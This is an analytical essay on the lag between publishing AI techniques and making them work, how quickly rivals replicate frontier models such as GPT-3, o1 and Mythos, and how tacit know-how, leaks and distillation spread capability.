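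### Waiting for somebody to believe in it

To build a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise to photographs in small steps until nothing recognisable is left, then trains a network to undo each step. The trained network can start from pure noise and produce a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in March 2015, but most researchers preferred a 2014 method, generative adversarial networks, which made sharper pictures much faster.

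In June 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel got excellent pictures from diffusion by simplifying the training goal and using a better network. Training their model for small images took less than 11 hours on hardware comparable to eight data-centre graphics processors. On chips 15 times slower it would have taken about a week, which a university laboratory could have managed in 2015. So a lack of compute doesn't explain the first five years. Few people were working on the method, and they hadn't yet found the changes that made it good. Once the method looked promising, OpenAI took only 22 months to produce DALL·E 2, even though that also required connecting pictures to text and training on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

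The Transformer seems at first to be a case of waiting for compute. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the five years between the Transformer paper and ChatGPT to scaling up. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the training in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight processors. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times as much.

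But hardware did not become 8,000 times cheaper in three years. Barnett cites an improvement in computing power per dollar of about 1.3-fold a year, which gives

$$1.3^3 \approx 2.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8{,}000}{2.2} \approx 3{,}600$$

Cheaper chips therefore account for a factor of about two, and nearly all the rest came from using more chips for longer. GPT-3's training cost roughly $5 million by outside estimates, so the same run might have cost $11 million in 2017. Large technology companies could easily have afforded that, but they had little reason to expect the run to work. OpenAI gained confidence by first building two smaller versions, in 2018 and 2019.

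Engineering also took some of the time. A network as big as GPT-3 doesn't fit on one chip, and Barnett dates three important methods for spreading the work over many chips to between November 2018 and October 2019. A company that had decided to spend the money in 2017 would first have had to invent these methods or similar ones.

Compute explains much less of the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. InstructGPT already followed instructions well in January 2022, but OpenAI took another ten months to release a similar model in a free chat window. The company had most of what it needed and didn't foresee how many people would want a free chatbot.

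### Waiting for a better model

Learning from human preferences appeared on 12 June 2017, the same day as the Transformer paper. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was closer to what they wanted. One network learned to predict the answers, and a second was trained to do what the first rated highly. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

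The method had little commercial use until there was a model capable enough to be worth applying it to. OpenAI researchers tried it on GPT-2 in 2019 and on text summaries in 2020. GPT-3 could do a wide range of tasks but often ignored what its user had asked for, so they had a good reason to use the method on a large scale. InstructGPT followed 20 months after GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

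Training on problems whose answers can be checked also didn't work until models improved. Like other reinforcement learning, it strengthens whatever led to success, so it only works if some attempts succeed. If a developer allows 64 attempts at each problem, and the model fails all 64 on one of them, there is no success on that problem to strengthen.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
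|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% |

In the top row, almost all the computation produces nothing to learn from. The same method can therefore go from hopeless to effective when models get moderately better.

The starting date for o1 is debatable. The table uses March 2022, when Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, which trained a model on those of its own worked solutions that reached the right answer. Patel counts from the launch of GPT-4 and gives the lag as two years, though it was 18 months. He argues that even an idea that sounds this simple takes a lot of debugging and many discarded alternatives. That seems right, but OpenAI did the work in private, so outsiders can't tell when the debugging started or how long it took.

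### Seven months of engineering

Muon is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Ordinary optimisers tend to make large changes along a few directions, meaning combinations of weights that move together, and tiny changes along the rest. If the changes in three directions have sizes 10, 1 and 0.1, the first swamps the others. Muon makes them all roughly equal, so the network also learns from patterns that rarely show up. In matrix terms, it replaces a proposed change

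$$G = U S V^{\mathsf T} \quad\text{with}\quad U V^{\mathsf T}$$

where *S* holds the sizes and *U* and *V* hold the directions.

Keller Jordan and colleagues tried the Muon optimiser in a public race to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In October 2024 Muon made the record run 35% faster, and seven different people then set the next twelve records, all using it. Anyone who thought the older optimiser, AdamW, was just as good could have switched back and taken the record if they were right. Jordan's *Muon optimizer* reports a gain in sample efficiency of more than 30%, for less than 3% more running time.

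When Jordan and colleagues published their write-up that December, they didn't know whether Muon would work for large models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that at first it didn't work very well. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported in February that its advantage shrank as models grew, and they fixed three problems:

- Some weights kept growing until they strained the number format that the chips use. The researchers added weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.
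- The typical change to each weight depended on the shape of the block it belonged to. In a block of 256 by 256 weights the change was 1/16, but in one of 16,384 by 4,096 it was 1/128. The researchers rescaled the changes to match.
- Muon needs to see a whole block at once, whereas developers normally split blocks between chips. The researchers wrote a version that gathers the pieces, does the calculation and keeps only the part that each chip needs.

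With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW did for the same result, and Moonshot used it to train a model with 16 billion weights.

Another fault appeared at a larger scale. Transformers calculate attention scores, which determine how much each token influences the others. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that in a test model with 53 billion weights these scores soon passed 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. Moonshot's engineers added a rule that shrinks the weights that produce a score whenever it exceeds 100. They then trained Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden rise in error. Moonshot released the model on 11 July 2025 (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, 2025).

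Other developers adopted Muon and kept working on it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used it for most of the network and didn't need Moonshot's last fix, because its design already kept the scores under control. *EnergyCal* (2026) was still proposing a fix for sudden rises in error almost two years after the original write-up, which it dates to 8 December 2024.

Moonshot adopted Muon quickly partly because it already had the chips, the data and a working training system, so it could swap in one new part and measure the saving. Researchers had published optimisers based on the same idea in 2015 and 2022, but the 2022 version lost to a well-tuned standard method in its own authors' best tests. If Muon were dated from its earliest predecessor, as Wissner-Gross did with most of his algorithms, the lag would be ten years instead of seven months.

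### How long the engineering takes

For some of these techniques, we can identify when the main obstacle was gone and the remaining work was largely engineering. That point was the start of the Manhattan Project for the atomic bomb, the release of ImageNet for AlexNet, the 2020 paper for diffusion, and GPT-3 for learning from human preferences.

| Technique | Time before that moment | Time after it |
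|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 3 years 7 months | 2 years 11 months |
| Convolutional networks | about 20 years | about 3 years |
| Diffusion models | 5 years 3 months | 1 year 10 months |
| Human preferences | 2 years 11 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Muon | none | 7 months |
| CRISPR | none | 6 months |

The first column varies enormously, while the second stays between six months and three years. The division between them is rough, since building nuclear plants was both engineering and a way to obtain scarce material, and some doubt remained during AlexNet's last three years. It also relies on hindsight. A researcher in 2020 couldn't have known that diffusion had just passed its main obstacle, and might have thought the same about several methods that later stalled.

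### Are the lags getting shorter?

The lags in the first table shrink from 23 years for a technique published in 1989 to seven months for one published in 2024. Much of that decline could be an illusion, because recent ideas that will take a long time to work haven't worked yet. An idea from 2022, for example, can't yet have a lag of more than four years.

Suppose researchers publish 20 ideas every year, and that one takes a year to work, another takes two years, and so on up to 20. The average lag for each year's ideas is 10.5 years. By the end of 2026, all the ideas from 2006 have worked, so averaging their lags gives the correct figure. Only the four quickest ideas from 2022 have worked, and their average lag is 2.5 years. The lag seems to have fallen by about three-quarters, but only because the slower ideas from 2022 haven't worked yet.

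Starting from recent successes and looking back avoids this problem, but it still counts only ideas that worked. Barnett lists 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train two well-documented models. Of the 17 in DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek. When DeepSeek published its report in December 2024, those 12 ideas had been public for between eight months and almost 11 years, with a median of 3.2 years. The time from publication to first use was often shorter, since other developers had used many of them before DeepSeek did. The newest, published in April 2024, was Meta's method for training a model to predict several tokens at once.

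These quick successes show that a leading developer can now adopt an outside idea in less than a year, but not that this is new. LeCun's team used backpropagation to read postcodes three years after it became widely known, with far less money and computing power. Finding out whether lags have changed would require taking all the techniques published in certain years, following each year's group for the same length of time, and counting how many became useful, which neither Wissner-Gross nor Barnett did.

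A count of all published techniques would include the failures, which probably far outnumber the successes. Researchers have published many optimisers that supposedly beat AdamW, and developers ignored nearly all of them, often because the comparison used a badly tuned AdamW. In 2017, the year of the Transformer, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published capsule networks, a proposed replacement for convolutional networks that attracted much attention but never displaced them. A typical lag of four years applies only to ideas that eventually worked, and someone reading a promising new paper doesn't know whether its idea will.

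The lag between publication and a working system has probably shortened for improvements that developers can add to an existing LLM and test on a small one. Developers already have the data and chips, and training runs are so expensive that saving even 10% is worth a lot of money. The evidence for shorter lags is much weaker for ideas that look worse than LLMs in small tests, or that need a kind of data nobody has collected. Diffusion is the most recent example here of a method that looked worse than its rivals. Three researchers made it work five years after it was published, using fairly modest hardware.

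## How fast do others reproduce a system that works?

Other groups have taken between four months and about two years to match well-known AI systems. In most measurements made in 2026, this replication lag is between four and eight months.

### Copying GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept its weights private. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (late 2022), Ben Cottier traced who else had built a similar model. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and estimated when each was finished, what it cost and how it compared with GPT-3. Seven counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning roughly that they predicted text, used at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute and were about as capable as GPT-3 or better.

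Seven months after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. It published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so to outsiders the lag appeared to be about 18 months. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. Cottier thinks they mainly lacked the insight that such models were useful and that making them bigger would predictably improve them.

Outside researchers first got access to a model as good as GPT-3 after 23 months, when Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier counts a model as a replication if its makers train the same design from scratch and it scores within 2% of the original. OPT-175B was the only successful deliberate attempt he found. According to Meta's logbook, the main training run began in November 2021 and took only about two months, so most of the 23 months had passed before it started.

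| Cottier's estimate (90% range) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about one-seventh as much as OpenAI's. Meta's chips were up to six times more efficient, and by 2022 other developers had published tools and advice for training large models. If GPT-3's final run cost $5 million, as other outside estimates suggest, Meta's cost about a third as much. Meta still needed trial and error. For every dollar spent on the final run, it spent about $2.50 on other computing, compared with about $3 for OpenAI.

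Money could partly replace skill. Cottier estimated that a group with $10 million for compute needed only about four people, with two years of relevant experience between them, to reproduce the system. With $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have done so.

### Go, proteins and reasoning

The table compares GPT-3 with five other systems. The lag is the time from the first public result to a system that matched it on the test described below.

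| System | What outsiders had | Equal system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Method | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6½ months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Method | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months |
| | | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Result, then method and code from July 2021 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 19 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Result | First Chinese model to pass it, May 2024 | 14 months |
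| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Method | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Result | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

AlphaGo Zero was the self-taught version of DeepMind's Go program. Within weeks of DeepMind's paper, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto wrote an open version, Leela Zero. But he calculated that repeating the training on an ordinary computer would take about 1,700 years, so he asked volunteers to lend their machines. Facebook trained its own version, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 graphics processors in about two weeks. ELF OpenGo beat four top professionals 14–0, which showed that it was superhuman. The match didn't show that it was as strong as AlphaGo Zero, which nobody outside DeepMind could play against.

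DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It won a prediction contest in November 2020, when outsiders knew only the outline of the method. By the following summer, a University of Washington team had built RoseTTAFold, which was almost as accurate. In July 2021, DeepMind published the full method with the weights and the code to run the model, but not the code to train it. An academic group took another 11 months to train OpenFold, an equally accurate copy. Most biologists didn't need to wait for it because they could already use the original.

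In May 2024 DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, a version that also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but at first it held back the code and weights. Four months later the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which placed 77% of a standard set of drug-like molecules correctly, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.

OpenAI revealed even less about its reasoning model o1, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview and published both its method and its weights. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest, against 79.2% for the full o1, which had come out the month before. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% against o1's 75.7%. An updated R1 scored 142.2 on the broad Epoch Capabilities Index in May 2025, close to the full o1's 142.7.

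OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's method secret, but the first Chinese model to surpass it came 14 months later, according to Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries. That lag was probably longer than R1's because GPT-4 required an enormous training run, whereas DeepSeek already had a strong language model and could turn it into R1 with extra training. DeepSeek later said this extra training had cost $294,000. In these cases, how much the original developer published predicts the lag poorly, and whether a rival already has most of the parts seems to matter more.

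These are also systems that many people wanted to copy, so the lags may be too short for less famous ones.

### How far behind are followers in 2026?

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights, while the leading American ones are closed. The gap between open and closed models is now about the same as the gap between China and the United States for this reason. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index, between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it put the gap at four months, or 8 points.

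A follower can take longer than four months to match a new model even when the reported gap is four months. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, beating GPT-5 after a replication lag of about eight and a half months. But gap estimates usually count only the time that closed models had been clearly ahead of 151.6, which was the five months since Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's average is lower still because it treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average rose from four months to six.

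The choice of tests matters just as much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. V4 Pro scored 90% to Claude Opus 4.6's 91% on a public set of science questions, but 44% to 60% on an unpublished test of translating programs into other languages. CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese rival, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

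*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trail closed models by 8–10 months on private benchmarks but only 4–6 months on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, intentionally or not, so the 8–10 month estimate is probably more accurate.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and estimates of how far it trails the frontier vary by measure. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one public ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to agent tasks and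 short programming tasks, at which K3 is strong. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models in hacking tests.

K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Is the gap closing?

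The time others take to catch up has varied. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. SemiAnalysis gave them composite scores of 94.1 and 95.5, respectively. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 the next month, according to *How far behind are open models?*. In mid-2026 it seemed to be narrowing again. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a model from six months earlier.

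Extrapolating from such periods is risky. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used the shrinking gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index to predict the day it would reach zero. On that day, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. These scores are from a tracker kept by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, which uses a fixed early version of an Artificial Analysis index, so later changes to the tests don't affect it. K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind an equal closed model when it came out.

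The current version of the Artificial Analysis index shows a wider gap, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as they lose access to chips and the outputs of American models. Part of the wider gap comes from tests that Artificial Analysis added recently, but nothing in these figures suggests that followers are about to catch up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that Chinese models have trailed in evaluations throughout the past year, although commentators often describe them as catching up.

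### Following a jump

Most of these gaps come from steady progress, and a sudden advance might be harder to copy. A recent test came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

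Before those jumps, open models had been catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best ones 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But the institute warned that the narrower gap didn't show whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Mythos was announced. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it, like Mythos, could build complete attacks on its own. It was probably not as good at this as Mythos. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Mythos was announced. So a follower reproduced the ability to build complete attacks within about four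 months, but needed longer to do it as well as Mythos.

Public dates also leave out the time a developer spends with a finished model before announcing it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In July, scaling01 extrapolated the trend in Chinese models and expected one to match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. That is about twice the gap the same analyst found by looking back from Kimi K3, because the best American models had since improved sharply.

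### How quickly copying gets cheaper

A follower usually needs less computing power than the original developer did. In Go, for example, the programmer David Wu described KataGo in February 2019, ten months after Facebook's ELF OpenGo. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. That is at most 570 processor-days, roughly a fiftieth of the about 28,000 used for ELF OpenGo.

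Catch-up efficiency is the rate at which the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Ho and colleagues put it at about threefold a year, but their figure stops at 2023 and covers only the stage in which models learn to predict text. In December 2025, an analyst estimated that the rate for complete models had since been 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, the analyst found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. The median rate across all the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward scores with better data was 57-fold. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba fit this range. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, performed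 better and used about a tenth of the compute, which works out to 40-fold a year.

The method is fragile, and the rates for individual scores ran from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One problem is that the first model to reach a score may have been wasteful. Epoch AI's rough estimates show how much this can matter:

| Model | Released | Score on Epoch's index | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
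| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

Starting from Grok 4, the compute needed seems to have fallen 86-fold in under seven months. GPT-5 did better than Grok 4 only a month later, with less than a seventh of the compute. That first saving mainly shows that Grok 4 used far more compute than necessary, because a month of new discoveries can't account for most of it.

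The December estimate left out Grok 4 because its compute was very uncertain. A critic argued that two other wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, still accounted for most of the result. When the analyst removed them, the higher figure fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then accepted that the two models were not the main cause.

Other objections are harder to answer. Later models were trained more specifically for the tests in the index, and some test questions may have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also do more of their computing when people use them, which a count of training compute leaves out. The critic nonetheless agreed that threefold was too low a rate for catching up. The analyst's best guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

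To see what these rates mean for a follower, suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $100 million. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a follower with 1/*k* of the leader's compute can match the model after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

The last column of the table gives this wait for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Fall in compute each year | Compute needed one year later | Cost one year later | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
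|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $33 million | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $6.3 million | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million | 7 months |

At the old rate, a follower a year behind still needs a large company's budget, but at the newer rates a well-funded start-up could afford the same model. These costs assume that chip prices stay the same and that the follower already knows how to do the training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar trend in the hardware needed to run models. In August 2025, models that fitted on a consumer graphics card could match the best models from a year or less before.

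The recent Chinese models provide a rough check on these rates. If Kimi K2.6 took about as much compute as K2.5, it overtook GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute. That implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 30-fold a year, which is within the December range, although some of the saving may have come from training on the outputs of stronger models. At that rate, a leader with ten times its rivals' compute would stay about eight months ahead, and one with a hundred times as much would stay about 16 months ahead.

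## How does technical know-how spread, and can it be held back?

A group that wants to reproduce someone else's AI system can read the developer's papers, hire its staff, listen to gossip, study the finished product or train on its answers. Papers and files carry knowledge that people can write down, but a lot of practical skill is tacit, meaning the people who have it can't fully put it into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of cycling. Most people can ride a bicycle, but nobody teaches children to do it with a list of instructions.

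### A laser that nobody could build from papers

In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. It was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that he met nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful groups visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or took on someone who had worked there.

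Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. One of the Canadians told him that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Scientists often answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors had to know what to ask.

The inventors also didn't know which details mattered. They gave other groups equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and one laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing the knowledge that rough electrodes worked would have saved about six months and £2,000.

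Written instructions can improve, though. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but one American group still telephoned the authors before following it. Good groups can also reinvent what they aren't told. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

A lack of skill can delay people for much longer. In the 1970s and 1980s, Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists took twenty years to repeat the result, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

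### A bomb from a detailed description

The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 is a test of how much a capable group can do with a very good written description. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed account of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

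MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, quotes the project's leader, Yuli Khariton, as saying that his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Khariton had asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. Engineering caused more trouble than physics, especially casting large blocks of explosive without flaws and making them detonate at the same instant. But the stolen description made the team confident enough to pursue fewer alternatives than the Americans had.

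The four years reflect more than the difficulty of acquiring tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. Britain took about five years to copy the same bomb, even though it had documents and several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie also acknowledges that the first tests in other countries all seem to have worked, which counts against the idea that the skill was very hard to acquire.

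*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it.

### Code, weights and people

An exact copy of a program does what the original does, which isn't true of a laser or a block of explosive. Code also records many practical choices that a paper leaves out. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but Meta and several other developers built their own versions of the model using Megatron-LM, a tool Nvidia published for training large models across many chips. Code still leaves out the training data, the chips and usually the reasons for each setting.

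Once a model's weights are published, anyone with enough chips can immediately run and adapt it, without knowing how to train one. AlphaFold 2's weights, for example, were useful to biologists long before anyone outside DeepMind could train an equally good model. But people can't learn how to train a better model from the weights alone.

Staff who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, among them Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. They knew how to train such a model, but they still had to raise money, obtain chips and write new code. One person also knows only part of a large system, so a rival may need to hire several people.

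### How quickly secrets leak

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms about how soon their rivals learned of their plans and technology. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. Competitors may therefore hear of a three-year project before it is half finished.

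Copying a product takes more than knowing how it works. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators took about 70% as long as the original developer and spent about 65% as much. These averages include estimates for 14 products that nobody had yet copied. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, often because the inventor had know-how that its patents didn't disclose.

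Researchers also take time to build on what they read. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long scientific papers took to be cited elsewhere, and found a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology.

AI companies leak too. A journalist appears to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel suggests that some combination of poaching, rumour and reverse engineering has stopped any lab from keeping a big lead, but he doesn't know which matters most.

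People can learn a good deal by studying a released product. Users of o1 could see that it spent longer on harder problems and did better as a result. From this, rivals could infer what kind of training to try, even though they could not see the training itself or most of the reasoning.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher assigns 70% to "large", 25% to "big" and 5% to "huge", the student is trained on all three numbers and learns that the words are near substitutes. A rival who can only send the teacher questions over the internet usually gets one answer at a time, so the rival's student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

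The method can still work very well. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead had a model of the same size learn through its own trial and error, that model scored 47%.

American companies say that rivals distill their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders can't check its logs.

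If the figures are right, how much the exchanges matter depends on the stage of training. At 2,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would come to 6.8 billion tokens, about 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion it used to train Kimi K2. That would add little to a model's basic knowledge of language and the world. But 3.4 million is more than four times the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models to reason, so the exchanges could matter a lot in the later stages.

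Distillation would be less useful for copying a new way of learning. The student model acquires the teacher's current skills but still learns in the old way. A rival could copy a continually learning system's skills at one point in time, but the copy would go out of date as the original kept learning.

### What sped up and slowed down the copying of GPT-3

Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 and similar models is the most detailed attempt to find out which of these channels mattered for a large AI system. Nine similar models came before Meta's OPT-175B, and he attributes all of them to incremental research, in which developers changed something, such as the size or the language, instead of copying GPT-3 exactly. He thinks they did this because a new result is more useful and attracts more attention. He knew of no case in which anyone had leaked or stolen such a model.

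Just knowing that GPT-3 worked also helped other labs. OpenAI deliberately made the paper dull and published it without the usual blog post. Public interest stayed low for about seven weeks, then rose sharply when early users posted examples of the model doing things like writing working code. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that DeepMind was already scaling up language models but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

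The laser spread in a similar way. Its inventors built it after being told the principle couldn't work, and most British scientists learned of their success from a short note in *New Scientist*. The note gave them a reason to try building one, though it didn't explain how.

Compute was the biggest obstacle to copying GPT-3. Cottier estimates that it made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, failed to match GPT-3 because it couldn't get enough chips. One of its main contributors thought there was a 40–50% chance that the group had enough skill. Some groups got the compute they needed from sponsors. For example, French research agencies provided €3 million worth for BLOOM, an open model.

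Expertise was the next obstacle. With the possible exception of BLOOM, only companies with teams of ten or more succeeded. Skill in running thousands of chips together was scarcer than ideas, which the papers had already supplied.

Each release also made the next copy easier to produce, which Cottier calls a diffusion cascade. He ranks free training software as the most important part, followed by the details that accumulate across many papers, then smaller models and datasets. A developer that withholds only its weights therefore doesn't stop most of the cascade.

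Delaying publication slowed the spread of know-how to some extent. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months earlier. If OpenAI had published nothing about GPT-3 or the research behind it, he thinks someone else would have built a similar model about six months later, with a range of 1 to 18 months. These are one researcher's judgments about a single kind of model.

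### What companies reveal now

The leading American companies publish far less about their methods than they did in 2020. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data, compute and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI also gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning. The companies still publish test scores and long reports on safety testing, from which rivals can learn what is possible but not how to do it.

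Chinese developers publish much of the technical detail that other laboratories leave out. Moonshot and DeepSeek release model weights along with detailed reports, including the fixes that made the Muon optimiser work at scale. A method that one laboratory keeps secret may therefore become public when another works it out and publishes it.

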